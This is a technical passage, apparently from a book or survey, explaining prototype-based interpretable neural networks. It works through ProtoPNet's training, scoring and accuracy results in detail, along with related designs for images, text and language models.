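The term z·z is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The other terms form a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights 2c, plus a constant, and the last layer of a standard network computes the same kind of sum. The same is true of Li's network in the special case of one prototype per class. Measuring distances to prototypes is therefore not enough to make a network interpretable. Any advantage in interpretability has to come from prototypes that people can recognize, which is why R₁, R₂ and the decoder matter.

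Another option is to keep all the real cases. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) runs a new image through a trained network and, at every layer, finds the training images whose outputs are closest to the new image's. It then counts how many of these neighbours have a different class from the proposed answer. If there are five neighbours at each of three layers and 13 of the 15 are pandas, the answer "panda" has two mismatches. The answer's credibility is the share of held-out images with at least that many mismatches for their correct class.

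This makes it possible to detect when an input has no similar training examples. On distorted images and images from unfamiliar classes, average credibility was below 10 per cent, while an ordinary network's confidence was 20 to 50 per cent. The neighbours' classes can also differ between layers. If someone has altered a picture of a panda so that the network classifies it as a school bus, the neighbours may be pandas in the early layers and buses in the later ones. The neighbours are real images and need no decoder, but the method has to store every training image's output at every layer, and it doesn't produce a short list of typical cases.

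### Prototypes for sequences and text

A decoder is even less reliable for text, because a vector between two sentences may not decode to a sentence. Ming and Qu therefore dropped the decoder in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019). Their network, ProSeNet, handles sequences such as reviews, heartbeats and vehicle fault codes. Its encoder is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and summarizes it in a vector. Every few rounds of training, the program replaces each prototype with the vector of the closest training sequence, so a reader always sees a real sequence.

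ProSeNet also classifies by resemblance, not by elimination. It converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d²), which is 1 for a perfect match, and allows no negative weights. In Ming and Qu's example, a review praises the pizza but complains of slow service. Its similarity is 0.69 to a prototype about good food and terrible service, which has a weight of 2.1 for "negative", and 0.30 to one about slow service, which has a weight of 1.1. The score for "negative" is 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1 = 1.78, most of it from the closest prototype.

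The most similar prototype doesn't always contribute most, because the weights have no upper limit. In another published example, a positive review has similarities of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.50 to three prototypes with weights of 1.58, 1.23 and 2.82. The contributions are 1.36, 0.84 and 1.41, so the least similar of the three contributes most. Saralajew and colleagues later described this problem.

Accuracy was close to that of ordinary recurrent networks:

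| Accuracy (%) | ProSeNet | Ordinary recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, positive or negative | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Protein families | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| Heartbeat types | 97.7 | 98.0 |

The two networks differ more on heartbeats than the heartbeat figure suggests. Precision, the share of heartbeats assigned to a type that really belong to it, averaged 85 per cent across the types for ProSeNet and 90 per cent for the ordinary network. But ProSeNet found more of the heartbeats of each type, 92.6 per cent against 89.3 per cent.

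Long prototypes are tiring to read, so Ming and Qu added a search that removes one element at a time while keeping the vector close to the original prototype. This cut the average protein prototype from 275 amino acids to 131 with no significant loss of accuracy, but a shortened prototype is only part of a real case.

Users can also add, edit or delete prototypes and retrain the network around them. Ming and Qu tested this with online workers, who chose which of three prototype reviews was closest in sentiment to a new one. ProSeNet's closest prototype matched the workers' most popular choice in 61.8 per cent of cases, while individual workers agreed with that choice 66.7 per cent of the time. After Ming and Qu replaced 13 prototypes and deleted five, the network matched the popular choice in 68.2 per cent of cases. Each round had about 60 usable questions, so the gain of roughly four answers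 is weak evidence that the editing helped.

ProtoTEx, a text classifier that detects propaganda, stayed closer to Li's design. Its loss includes counterparts of R₁ and R₂, and it uses separate prototypes for the presence and absence of features that support a class. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) adapted ProtoTEx, which had two classes, to distinguish several kinds of fallacy.

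### Prototypes in language models

A language model that writes text solves a classification problem at every step, choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. With 16,384 prototypes, a weight matrix like Li's would hold some 800 million weights. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller design called PRISM, which adds only 26 million parameters to a model with 1.6 billion.

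Just before choosing a token, a language model has summarized the text so far in a vector z, and an output matrix W turns z into a score for every token. PRISM finds the few prototypes most similar to z, for example 32, and adds them up, each multiplied by its similarity aᵢ. Whatever this sum leaves out is the residual r. The scores then split into parts:

Wz = Wr + Σᵢ aᵢWpᵢ

Each prototype raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens by a known amount. After "it can be fixed with a little" in a children's story, one prototype supported "bit", another "help", and a third "love" and "care". Users can also look up the training passages closest to each prototype. Ley and colleagues treat the prototypes as cluster centres and do not project them onto training passages, so the prototypes are not real passages.

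The loss includes versions of R₁ and R₂, which do the same job as in the car experiment. When Ley and colleagues left these two terms out of a small model trained on children's stories, the main prototype behind the word "cake" favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With the terms included, it favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". The loss on new text rose by less than 1 per cent. Adding prototypes to an already trained model worked much less well, so developers have to plan for them before training.

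Since r is defined as whatever the prototypes leave out, the parts always add up to Wz, which an ordinary model would also compute. The prototypes shape the model during training, but splitting up the scores afterwards changes no prediction. How much the split explains depends on how much the residual contributes. In the children's-story model, the typical probability of the correct token was about 29 per cent. It fell to 15 per cent without the residual and to about 0.01 per cent without the prototypes. The prototypes therefore contribute most of the prediction, but the unexplained part is still substantial.

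The effect on accuracy depended on the training data. After training on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, the largest PRISM model averaged 48.95 per cent on seven standard tests, against 48.89 per cent for an ordinary model. On a different mix that included code and scientific data, it averaged 47.3 per cent against the ordinary model's 49.7 per cent, and needed five times as much training text to match the ordinary model.

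Ley and colleagues also used the prototypes to change what the model writes. They picked out 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and subtracted five times each one's activation while the model generated text. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, and rated text quality stayed the same. This shows that the prototypes can be used to control the output. It is weaker evidence that they explain the original text, because the procedure did more than remove their contributions.

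PRISM's prototypes are at the end of the model and don't show why the earlier layers produced a particular z. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) puts prototypes deeper inside a language model, where they replace the attention mechanism that combines information from different words. Some came to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman". But these prototypes are parameter vectors that carry information through the network and don't represent stored cases.

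## ProtoPNet: prototypes of image parts

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2019) describes a network that compares parts of images. Two bird species may differ only in their head markings, but a network that compares whole images, such as Li and colleagues' digit classifier, has to combine every difference between two photographs into one distance.

ProtoPNet stores part-prototypes, vectors that each represent a region of an image, such as a bird's head. By the end of training, every part-prototype equals the features of one patch of a training photograph. ProtoPNet classifies a new bird by how closely parts of its photograph resemble these patches, and it can display the matching patches side by side as the explanation.

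### The bird benchmark

ProtoPNet's main test used CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues found the pictures through an image search on Flickr and had several online workers check each one (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Workers also drew a box around every bird, marked the positions of 15 body parts and recorded attributes such as belly colour. Most species have about 60 photographs, about 30 of them for training. Some pairs of species, especially among the sparrows, look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers.

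The first programs did badly on this task. In 2011, Wah and colleagues' baseline classified 10.3 per cent of the full photographs correctly. A second program, given the true position of every body part, reached 17.3 per cent. It used colours and "visual words", which are typical small patches described by hand-designed features. Visual words are also prototypes of image parts, but engineers fixed the features beforehand and chose the patches in a separate step. ProtoPNet learns its features, prototypes and classifier from the same training signal. It uses the species labels and, in the main experiments, the boxes to crop the photographs, but none of the body-part labels.

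Caltech warns on the data set's page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet. Chen and colleagues started from networks trained on ImageNet, so the networks may already have learned from some of the test images. This could raise all the scores on the benchmark a little, but it affects both ProtoPNet and the ordinary networks it is compared with.

### From a photograph to a grid of features

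A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. The backbone, the part of a network that turns an input into features, reduces them to a 7 × 7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 features at each position. Chen and colleagues tried six backbones from three families of image networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and added two small convolutional layers to each. The last of these layers keeps every feature between 0 and 1.

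The grid preserves the layout of the photograph. If the bird's head is in the upper right, the vectors in the upper right of the grid describe it. ProtoPNet treats each of the 49 vectors as one patch of the image in the latent space. Many ordinary networks average the vectors at this point, which discards their positions.

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total, and each is a vector of the same length as a patch. The prototype layer computes the squared distance d² from a prototype to each of the 49 patches, then converts it into a similarity:

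similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a patch matches the prototype exactly. The published code sets it to 0.0001, which gives these similarities:

| Squared distance d² | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 9.21 | 6.81 | 4.61 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

When the squared distance is between 0.001 and 0.1, making it ten times smaller adds about 2.2 points to the similarity score. Beyond a distance of 1, the score is already low and falls little further. One very close match can therefore count for more than two fair ones, as in Medin and Schaffer's theory of human categories. For example, a patch at 0.001 scores 6.81, while two patches at 0.1 score 4.80 together. A prototype that resembles nothing in the photograph adds almost nothing. In Li and colleagues' network, by contrast, distant prototypes had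 the most influence on the classification, because they ruled out their classes.

The 49 similarities for one prototype form a 7 × 7 similarity map. ProtoPNet keeps only the largest value in the map, so a head counts the same wherever it appears in the picture, and a prototype that matches two places counts once. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow in the paper, the largest similarity was 3.954 for the prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

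### A score sheet for a woodpecker

The last layer computes each species' score as a weighted sum of the 2,000 maxima. After training, the weights that connect a species to other species' prototypes are close to zero, so its score depends almost entirely on the similarities to its own ten prototypes and their ten weights. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the next table gives the published figures for the three strongest prototypes of the correct species and of an incorrect one, the red-cockaded woodpecker.

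| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied, third | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, total for all prototypes** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded, first | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded, second | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded, third | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
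| **Red-cockaded, total for all prototypes** | | | **16.886** |

The weights are nearly equal, so the similarities determine the result. With ε = 0.0001, the head's similarity of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014. The best red-cockaded prototype has a squared distance of about 0.094, nearly 70 times as large.

The totals are the actual scores from which the network computes its prediction, so the explanation is built in and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the three visible rows for the red-bellied woodpecker account for only 16.929 of its 32.736 points, so almost half of the score comes from prototypes that the published figure leaves out. A complete sheet would have ten main rows for each species, which is manageable for two species but long for 200.

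The totals are also a poor guide to confidence. Softmax turns the 15.85-point gap between the two woodpeckers into odds of more than seven million to one. Such odds are hard to take literally when the network misclassified about a fifth of the test birds. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) asked whether the similarity scores relate meaningfully to the prediction's confidence, and the score sheet alone isn't enough to answer that question.

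Score sheets also help users examine mistakes. In a 2018 preprint with the same title, Chen and colleagues gave an example in which an earlier version of the network mistook a Wilson's warbler for a prothonotary warbler, giving the wrong species 18.698 points and the right one 15.979. The bird's head scored higher on a prothonotary prototype than on two Wilson's warbler prototypes that also matched the head. The score sheet shows which comparison went wrong, but not why the backbone placed the two heads so close together.

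### Stage one: learning the features and the prototypes

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototype vectors together, so that patches useful for recognizing a species gather around that species' prototypes. The loss is:

L = E + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

E is the usual classification loss. The other two terms use each image's patches z and the prototypes pⱼ:

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖², over the patches of image i and the prototypes of its own class

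Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖², over the patches of image i and the prototypes of all other classes

The cluster cost, Clst, is low when every image has at least one patch near a prototype of its own species. The separation cost, Sep, has a minus sign, so it is low when every patch is far from other species' prototypes. In the preprint, λ₁ was 1 and λ₂ was 0.1 for images of this size. Suppose a photograph of a house wren has a patch at a squared distance of 0.4 from a house wren prototype and another at 0.3 from a rock wren prototype. The two terms add 0.4 − 0.03 = 0.37 to the loss for this image. If training changes the distances to 0.1 and 1.5, they add 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05.

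The separation cost was the newer idea. Every photograph of a house wren might contain a patch of plain brown feathers that lies close to a house wren prototype, but if many other birds have similar feathers, the separation cost penalizes the prototype for matching them. This pushes prototypes towards features that distinguish their species from the others.

During this stage, the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a species and its own prototypes and at −0.5 between a species and other species' prototypes. An image that resembles another species' prototype therefore gets a lower score for its correct species. Because the weights are fixed, the network has to reduce its classification loss by improving the features or the prototypes rather than by giving an unhelpful prototype an odd weight.

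According to the preprint, Chen and colleagues began the first stage by training only the two new layers and the prototypes for five passes through the training images, leaving the pretrained layers unchanged. They then trained everything together for six more passes, with smaller steps for the pretrained layers. They had enlarged the training set from about 30 to about 1,200 images per species by rotating, skewing and flipping the photographs.

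Neither cost forces the prototypes to be parts of a bird. Some prototypes in the preprint showed green background, and one matched the leaves behind a downy woodpecker. Chen and colleagues pointed out that background can be useful, since a bird among leaves is unlikely to be a seabird, but many species live in woods. The cluster cost is also low when just one of a species' ten prototypes is close to one patch, so it doesn't make the ten different from each other.

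### Stage two: projection onto real patches

The prototype vectors from the first stage can lie anywhere in the latent space, and no picture corresponds to them. The second stage, projection, replaces each one with the vector of the closest patch from any training image of the same species. If a species has 30 training photographs of 49 patches each, each of its prototypes has 1,470 candidates. For example, a prototype with two features at (0.30, 0.60) moves to (0.32, 0.61) if that is the closest patch.

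After projection, the prototype layer compares new images with real cases, and a user can see what a prototype stands for by looking at the photograph it came from. The restriction to the same species matters because each prototype serves as evidence for that species. Without the restriction, a house wren prototype could become a patch of a rock wren.

Two prototypes can correspond to the same image patch. In the preprint's score sheet for a common tern, the second and third prototypes were identical, each with a weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues suggested treating them as one prototype with a weight of 2.646, which leaves the score unchanged. The model can therefore have fewer than 2,000 distinct prototypes, and a species whose prototypes coincide has fewer kinds of evidence than the design provides for.

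Chen and colleagues also described an optional pruning step that removes prototypes not specific to their species, such as patches of background. It finds the six training patches closest to each prototype and deletes the prototype if fewer than three of them come from images of its species.

### Stage three: refitting the last layer

The third stage freezes the backbone and the prototypes and adjusts the weights of the last layer. It minimizes the classification loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting each species to the other species' prototypes. These weights started at −0.5, and the penalty moves them towards zero.

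With negative weights, the network classifies by elimination. For example, it labels a bird a common tern because one patch looks unlike a black tern. Chen and colleagues wanted explanations based on resemblance, which are easier to follow. Reducing the other weights to nearly zero also shortens the score sheet from 2,000 rows per species to about ten.

With everything else frozen, the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. Refitting the weights to the prototypes' final positions can also recover some of the accuracy lost in projection. The three-stage cycle can run several times.

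### When projection leaves the prediction unchanged

Projection moves the prototypes and so changes every similarity. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem about when this is harmless for an image that the network classified correctly beforehand. If the prototypes move only a little and the top two classes are far enough apart, the predicted class stays the same. The main assumptions are:

1. The patch of the image closest to each prototype before projection is still the closest afterwards.
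2. Each prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance from that patch, and the correct class's prototypes are fairly close to the image to begin with.
3. Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
4. Each class gives a weight of 1 to its own prototypes and 0 to all others.

A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how far the prototypes may move. Under these assumptions, the correct class's score falls by at most

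Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and no other class's score rises by more than Δ. A lead of at least 2Δ is therefore safe. With ten prototypes per class and δ = 0.2, the correct class's prototypes may move by up to 9.5 per cent of their distance from the image's patches. Δ is then 7.7, so the required lead is 15.4 points.

This bound is cautious. If the two-feature prototype above is compared with an image patch at (0.30, 0.90), projection changes the distance from 0.30 to 0.29 and the similarity from 2.49 to 2.55. The theorem allows each prototype's contribution to change by 0.77, more than ten times the change in similarity here.

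The bound covers only predictions with a large lead. However small δ is, the required lead for ten prototypes stays above 20 log 2, or 13.9 points. The woodpecker's lead of 15.85 would be large enough, but the common tern in the preprint was almost tied with a black tern. The fourth assumption also differs from the actual training, in which the weights for other species are −0.5 during projection.

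The theorem is therefore more useful as an explanation of why projection can be harmless than as a guarantee for a particular network. In practice, whether projection is harmless depends on how tightly the first stage has gathered the patches around the prototypes. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) noted in *This Looks Better than That* that projection may reduce accuracy early in training and that this effect later subsides.

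### How ProtoPNet draws a prototype

After projection, a prototype is identical to one of 49 vectors from a known photograph. To show the prototype as a picture, the program runs that photograph through the network and computes the prototype's similarity map. It enlarges the map from 7 × 7 to 224 × 224 by interpolation, then draws the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel with a value at or above the map's 95th percentile. The part of the photograph inside the rectangle is the picture of the prototype.

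The same procedure draws a rectangle on a new photograph around the part that resembles the prototype. The explanation is that this part of the new bird looks like the part marked on a training bird.

The top 5 per cent of a 224 × 224 map is about 2,500 pixels. If they form one square, it is 50 pixels on each side, compared with 32 for a single cell of the grid. If they form two separate spots, the rectangle also covers the area between them. The percentile depends only on how the pixels rank within one map, so even a prototype that matches nothing well gets a rectangle. A reader therefore needs the similarity score as well as the picture.

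The rectangle is also an approximation because the convolutional layers repeatedly combine information from neighbouring positions, so a vector in the grid also depends on pixels well outside its own cell. The problem is greater in vision transformers, which mix information across the whole image. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) ran ProtoPNet on a vision transformer backbone. When they encoded each explained region alone, its accuracy on the birds fell by 40 percentage points.

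### The scores of 2019

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet on each backbone with an ordinary network built on the same one. These were the results on cropped bird photographs:

| Accuracy (%) | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
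| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network on the two VGG backbones and up to 3.5 points less accurate on the other four, a difference of about 200 of the 5,794 test photographs. This was stronger evidence for Rudin's view of interpretable models than the digit results, because the images were natural photographs and the classes were hard to tell apart. But the best ordinary network in the table was still about 2 points more accurate than the best ProtoPNet.

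ProtoPNet's advantage on VGG-16 depends on the baseline. In 2019 Chen and colleagues compared its accuracy of 76.1 per cent with 74.6 per cent for a baseline network. The preprint had used a published figure of 76.4 per cent for VGG-16 on cropped images. The published network may have been trained differently or used larger images, so neither comparison is clearly better. The safer conclusion is that the two kinds of network were about equally accurate on this backbone.

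Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets, built on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, raised the accuracy to 84.8 per cent, close to that of the best image classifiers of the time. It also made the explanation three times as long, with 30 prototypes per species and 6,000 in total. Combining ordinary networks usually improves their accuracy too, so comparing three ProtoPNets with one ordinary network favours ProtoPNet.

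The second test used Stanford Cars, photographs of 196 car models. ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the matching ordinary networks, and a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 91.4 per cent. The preprint had used mammograms for the second test instead. There, the network correctly classified 82.6 per cent of the suspicious regions as benign or malignant, compared with 84.0 per cent for a published VGG-16 network and 59 per cent for always answering "benign".

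Other researchers did not always reach the published scores. Xu-Darme, Chihani and colleagues (2023) trained ProtoPNet with its original code and default settings. They got 75.1 per cent on the cropped birds with VGG-19, about 3 points below the published result, and 71.4 per cent on the cars with ResNet-50, a backbone the original paper had not used. One likely reason is that the design is sensitive to its training settings, so the defaults for one backbone or data set may work badly for another.

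The choice of distance contributes to this sensitivity. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how Chen and colleagues chose Euclidean distance and whether they had tried anything else. Willard and colleagues, from the same research group at Duke, later tested cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. On all six backbones they tried, the first cosine model, before any tuning, beat the best Euclidean model found by tuning. Moffett, Willard and colleagues confirmed in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that this change makes the original ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its settings.

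Later models have surpassed the 2019 scores. One of Willard and colleagues' models reached 86.2 per cent on uncropped bird photographs with only 253 prototypes, beating the original combination of three networks on cropped ones. *Geodesic Prototype Matching via Diffusion Maps for Interpretable Fine-Grained Recognition* (2025) reported 87.8 per cent for a single network. Its backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals, so part of the improvement over 2019 probably came from better features.

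### What ProtoPNet changed and what it kept

Chen and colleagues reported that Li and colleagues' decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes from natural photographs. Projection makes the decoder unnecessary. It also replaces R₁, the term that kept each prototype near some training image, because a projected prototype coincides with a training patch. The cluster cost replaces R₂, which kept each image near some prototype, but it requires only one patch of the image to be close and counts only prototypes of the image's own class.

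Assigning each prototype to a class also prevents mismatches like the one in Li and colleagues' model, where a prototype shaped like a 2 affected the scores for 7 and 8 more than the score for 2. In ProtoPNet, a prototype patch from a red-bellied woodpecker adds to that species' score with a weight near 1 and has almost no effect on the scores for other species.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture, but the third depends on training, and the background patches and duplicates in the preprint are exceptions.

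Chen and colleagues also described their work as closely related to the Bayesian Case Model. Both methods compare a new case with only the relevant part of a real example, which is a subspace of named features in the Bayesian Case Model and a region of a photograph in ProtoPNet. The prototype of the woodpecker's head excludes the wing, branch and sky in its source photograph, so a training image can supply a good example of a head even if the rest of the bird is hidden.

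Within the patch, however, ProtoPNet has no equivalent of a subspace, because the squared distance weights differences in all 128 or more features equally, and these features have no names. A rectangle around a woodpecker's red crown therefore shows where two birds are alike, but not whether they are alike in colour, shape or texture.

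## Designs that followed ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet gives each of the 200 bird species its own ten prototypes. Many species have yellow feathers or a dark eye, so the network stores many similar patches, and each new class adds ten more prototypes. Later designs still compare image parts but try to fix these and other problems.

### Sharing prototypes between species

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, trained an ordinary ProtoPNet and then merged its duplicates. Distance was a poor guide to which prototypes were duplicates, because ProtoPNet's separation cost pushes the prototypes of different species apart even when they show the same kind of eye. ProtoPShare instead checks whether two prototypes get similar scores on the training images. If g(x, p) is the highest similarity between prototype p and any patch of image x, then:

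similarity of p and q = 1 / Σₓ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

Suppose a leg prototype from one species scores 4.0, 1.0 and 3.5 on three photographs, and a leg prototype from another species scores 3.8, 1.2 and 3.5. The squared differences add up to 0.08, so the similarity is 1/0.08 = 12.5. A wing prototype with scores of 0.9, 4.1 and 1.0 has a similarity of 0.04 to the first leg prototype.

In each of the most similar pairs of prototypes, the program deletes one and adds its weights to the other's. The remaining prototype then counts as evidence for both species. The program refits the last layer after each round of merging. In one case, a single prototype replaced 18 prototypes from 17 species, all showing a belly paler than the wings.

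Merging reduced the 2,000 prototypes to 400 and gave an accuracy of 74.7 per cent on a ResNet-34 backbone, 4.5 percentage points below the full ProtoPNet's 79.2 per cent. Training many prototypes and merging them was still better than training a ProtoPNet with only two per species from the start, which reached 72.6 per cent.

ProtoPool learns which species share which prototypes during training, so it doesn't need to merge prototypes afterwards. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) gives the network a pool of 202 prototypes and each species up to ten slots. Each slot starts with the same probability, about 0.005, for every prototype. Training adjusts these probabilities together with the features. A slot's similarity to an image is the average of all the prototypes' similarities to that image, weighted by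 the slot's probabilities.

A slot that mixed many prototypes would be hard to explain, so each slot must end up with one. ProtoPool adds random noise to the slot's values, divides them by a temperature and applies a softmax. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on one prototype. For example, with values of 1.0 and 0.5 for two prototypes and no noise, the first gets a probability of 62 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 99 per cent at 0.1. A penalty discourages solutions in which two slots of one species have the same prototype.

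ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to discourage background prototypes. It subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the whole image from its maximum. A striped-wing prototype with a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52 scores 5.58. A leaf prototype with the same maximum would score 1.10 if leaves filled the picture and raised the average to 5.

Using a ResNet-34 backbone and 202 prototypes, ProtoPool reached 80.3 per cent accuracy, slightly more than ProtoPNet with about ten times as many prototypes. The smaller set leaves fewer patches to inspect for someone trying to understand the whole model, but the explanation of a single photograph is no shorter, because each species still has up to ten prototypes to compare.

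### A decision tree of prototypes

ProtoTree also shortens individual explanations. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) places one prototype at each branching point of a decision tree. An image goes right if it contains the prototype and left otherwise. During training the tree is "soft": every image goes both ways, with a probability for each direction. The probability of going right is exp(−d), where d is the distance from the prototype to the closest patch of the image.

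In one published example, the tree recognizes a scarlet tanager by its red chest and black wing and by the absence of a black stripe near the eye. The distances in this table are made up:

| Prototype | Distance | Probability that it is present | Branch | Probability of the path so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red chest | 0.1 | 0.90 | Present | 0.90 |
| Black wing | 0.2 | 0.82 | Present | 0.74 |
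| Black stripe near the eye | 2 | 0.14 | Absent | 0.64 |

The path ends at a leaf, which holds a learned probability for every species. If this leaf gives the scarlet tanager 98 per cent, the path contributes 0.64 × 0.98 = 0.63 to that species' total. The remaining 36 per cent of the probability goes to other leaves. The user can shorten the explanation by keeping only the most probable path. For the bird test images, this path gave the same answer as the soft tree 99.9 per cent of the time and contained 8.3 prototypes on average.

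A tree with nine levels has 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves gave either a high probability to one species or nearly equal probabilities to all 200. Removing the uninformative leaves, and the branches that led only to them, left about 202 prototypes and hardly changed the accuracy of 82.2 per cent. Projection also had little effect on accuracy, because the prototypes were already very close to real patches.

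ProtoPNet was designed to avoid treating a missing feature as evidence, but ProtoTree does use absence this way. Rymarczyk and colleagues objected that such a tree might classify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, which is true of many other species. Nauta and colleagues compared the process to the game *Guess Who?*, in which a "no" is as useful as a "yes". Absence is an efficient way to narrow down 200 species, but a path made mostly of absences barely describes the bird.

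Prototypes near the top of the tree are also less clear than those near the leaves, probably because each has to split a large and varied group of species in two. Some paths depend on the background. A white-breasted nuthatch's path included a patch of sky, and one branch used a green leaf to separate gray catbirds from black terns, which usually appear against sky or water.

### Making prototypes mean one thing

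A short list of prototypes is of little use if each one stands for several unrelated things. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with cartoons of children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network trained only on the labels "happy" and "sad" could learn one prototype that matches both suns and dogs. Pressure to use few prototypes encourages this, since the network can predict the labels without telling suns from dogs.

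PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it sees any class labels. It is trained on two altered copies of each photograph, for example with slightly different colours, to assign the same prototype to the same patch in both. A softmax gives each patch a probability for each prototype. The alignment loss is the negative natural logarithm of the dot product of a patch's lists of probabilities from the two copies, averaged over the patches. If the lists are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0), the dot product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If the second list is (0.1, 0.9, 0), the loss rises to 1.71.

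The network could make this loss zero by assigning every patch in every image to the same prototype. To prevent that, a second loss penalizes any prototype that appears nowhere in a batch of images. The penalty is nearly the same whether a prototype appears a few times or often, because some things, such as sky, are naturally common.

After this stage, PIP-Net learns a score sheet of non-negative weights that connect prototypes to classes. A prototype's presence score is its highest probability anywhere in the image, and a class's score is the weighted sum of the presence scores. During training, each class score s is replaced with log(s² + 1) before the softmax, which reduces the benefit of large scores and drives most weights to zero. On the birds, a version with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone kept 495 prototypes, of which about four on average supported the predicted species in a given photograph.

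An ordinary classifier's probabilities have to add up to 1, so it always favours some class. PIP-Net drops the softmax after training and can give every class a score near zero, which a user can treat as "none of these". Nauta and colleagues tested this on a network trained to recognise breeds of cats and dogs, with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of the pet photographs. The network accepted only 0.9 per cent of car photographs but 12.9 per cent of bird photographs, presumably because birds share more features with pets. PIP-Net can't count how often a feature appears, so two wheels and four wheels give the same presence score.

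A PIP-Net prototype is an output of the backbone, with no stored vector to project. PIP-Net illustrates each prototype with the training patches that activate it most. In Nauta and colleagues' test, 93 per cent of the top ten patches for a prototype showed the same body part, compared with 46 per cent for ProtoPNet. Part of this advantage depends on PIP-Net's finer grid of patches, 26 × 26 instead of the usual 7 × 7. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports only 34 per cent for PIP-Net with the usual grid and most of the backbone frozen.

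Even when a prototype is consistent, one picture doesn't show whether its colour, shape or texture matters. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposed ProtoConcepts, in which each prototype is a ball in the latent space that can contain many training patches. All patches inside the ball get the same similarity score. For example, if the ball ends at a squared distance of 0.1 from its centre, patches at 0.02 and 0.05 both get 2.40, the score ProtoPNet's formula gives at 0.1. ProtoPNet would give the two patches different scores.

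Because each prototype is a ball, the program can show any of the patches inside it as an equally valid picture of the prototype. The reader still has to guess what the patches have in common, but if they come from different parts of different birds and are all the same shade of blue, the reader can infer that colour matters. One loss term draws several prototypes of the right species towards each image, so that the balls contain more than one patch, and another keeps the balls small. Training needs no projection, and the program removes any ball that ends up empty. Ma and colleagues added this method to three existing designs, including ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, and accuracy stayed similar.

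LucidPPN (2025) deals with this ambiguity more directly by processing colour in one branch of the network and shape and texture in another, so it can show how much each branch contributed. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, it reached 81.5 per cent accuracy on the birds, almost 3 points less than PIP-Net, and it needs a separate model to find the bird's parts.

### Flexible shapes and levels of classes

ProtoPNet's prototypes usually cover a single cell of the feature grid. A larger prototype could capture the arrangement of a bird's eye, beak and throat, but a rigid one would stop matching when the bird turned its head. Deformable ProtoPNet, by Jon Donnelly, Alina Barnett and Chaofan Chen (2022), builds each prototype from several small parts that can shift position, and the network computes the shifts from the image. The explanation shows each prototype as several small boxes, which can spread out or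 move closer together as the pose changes.

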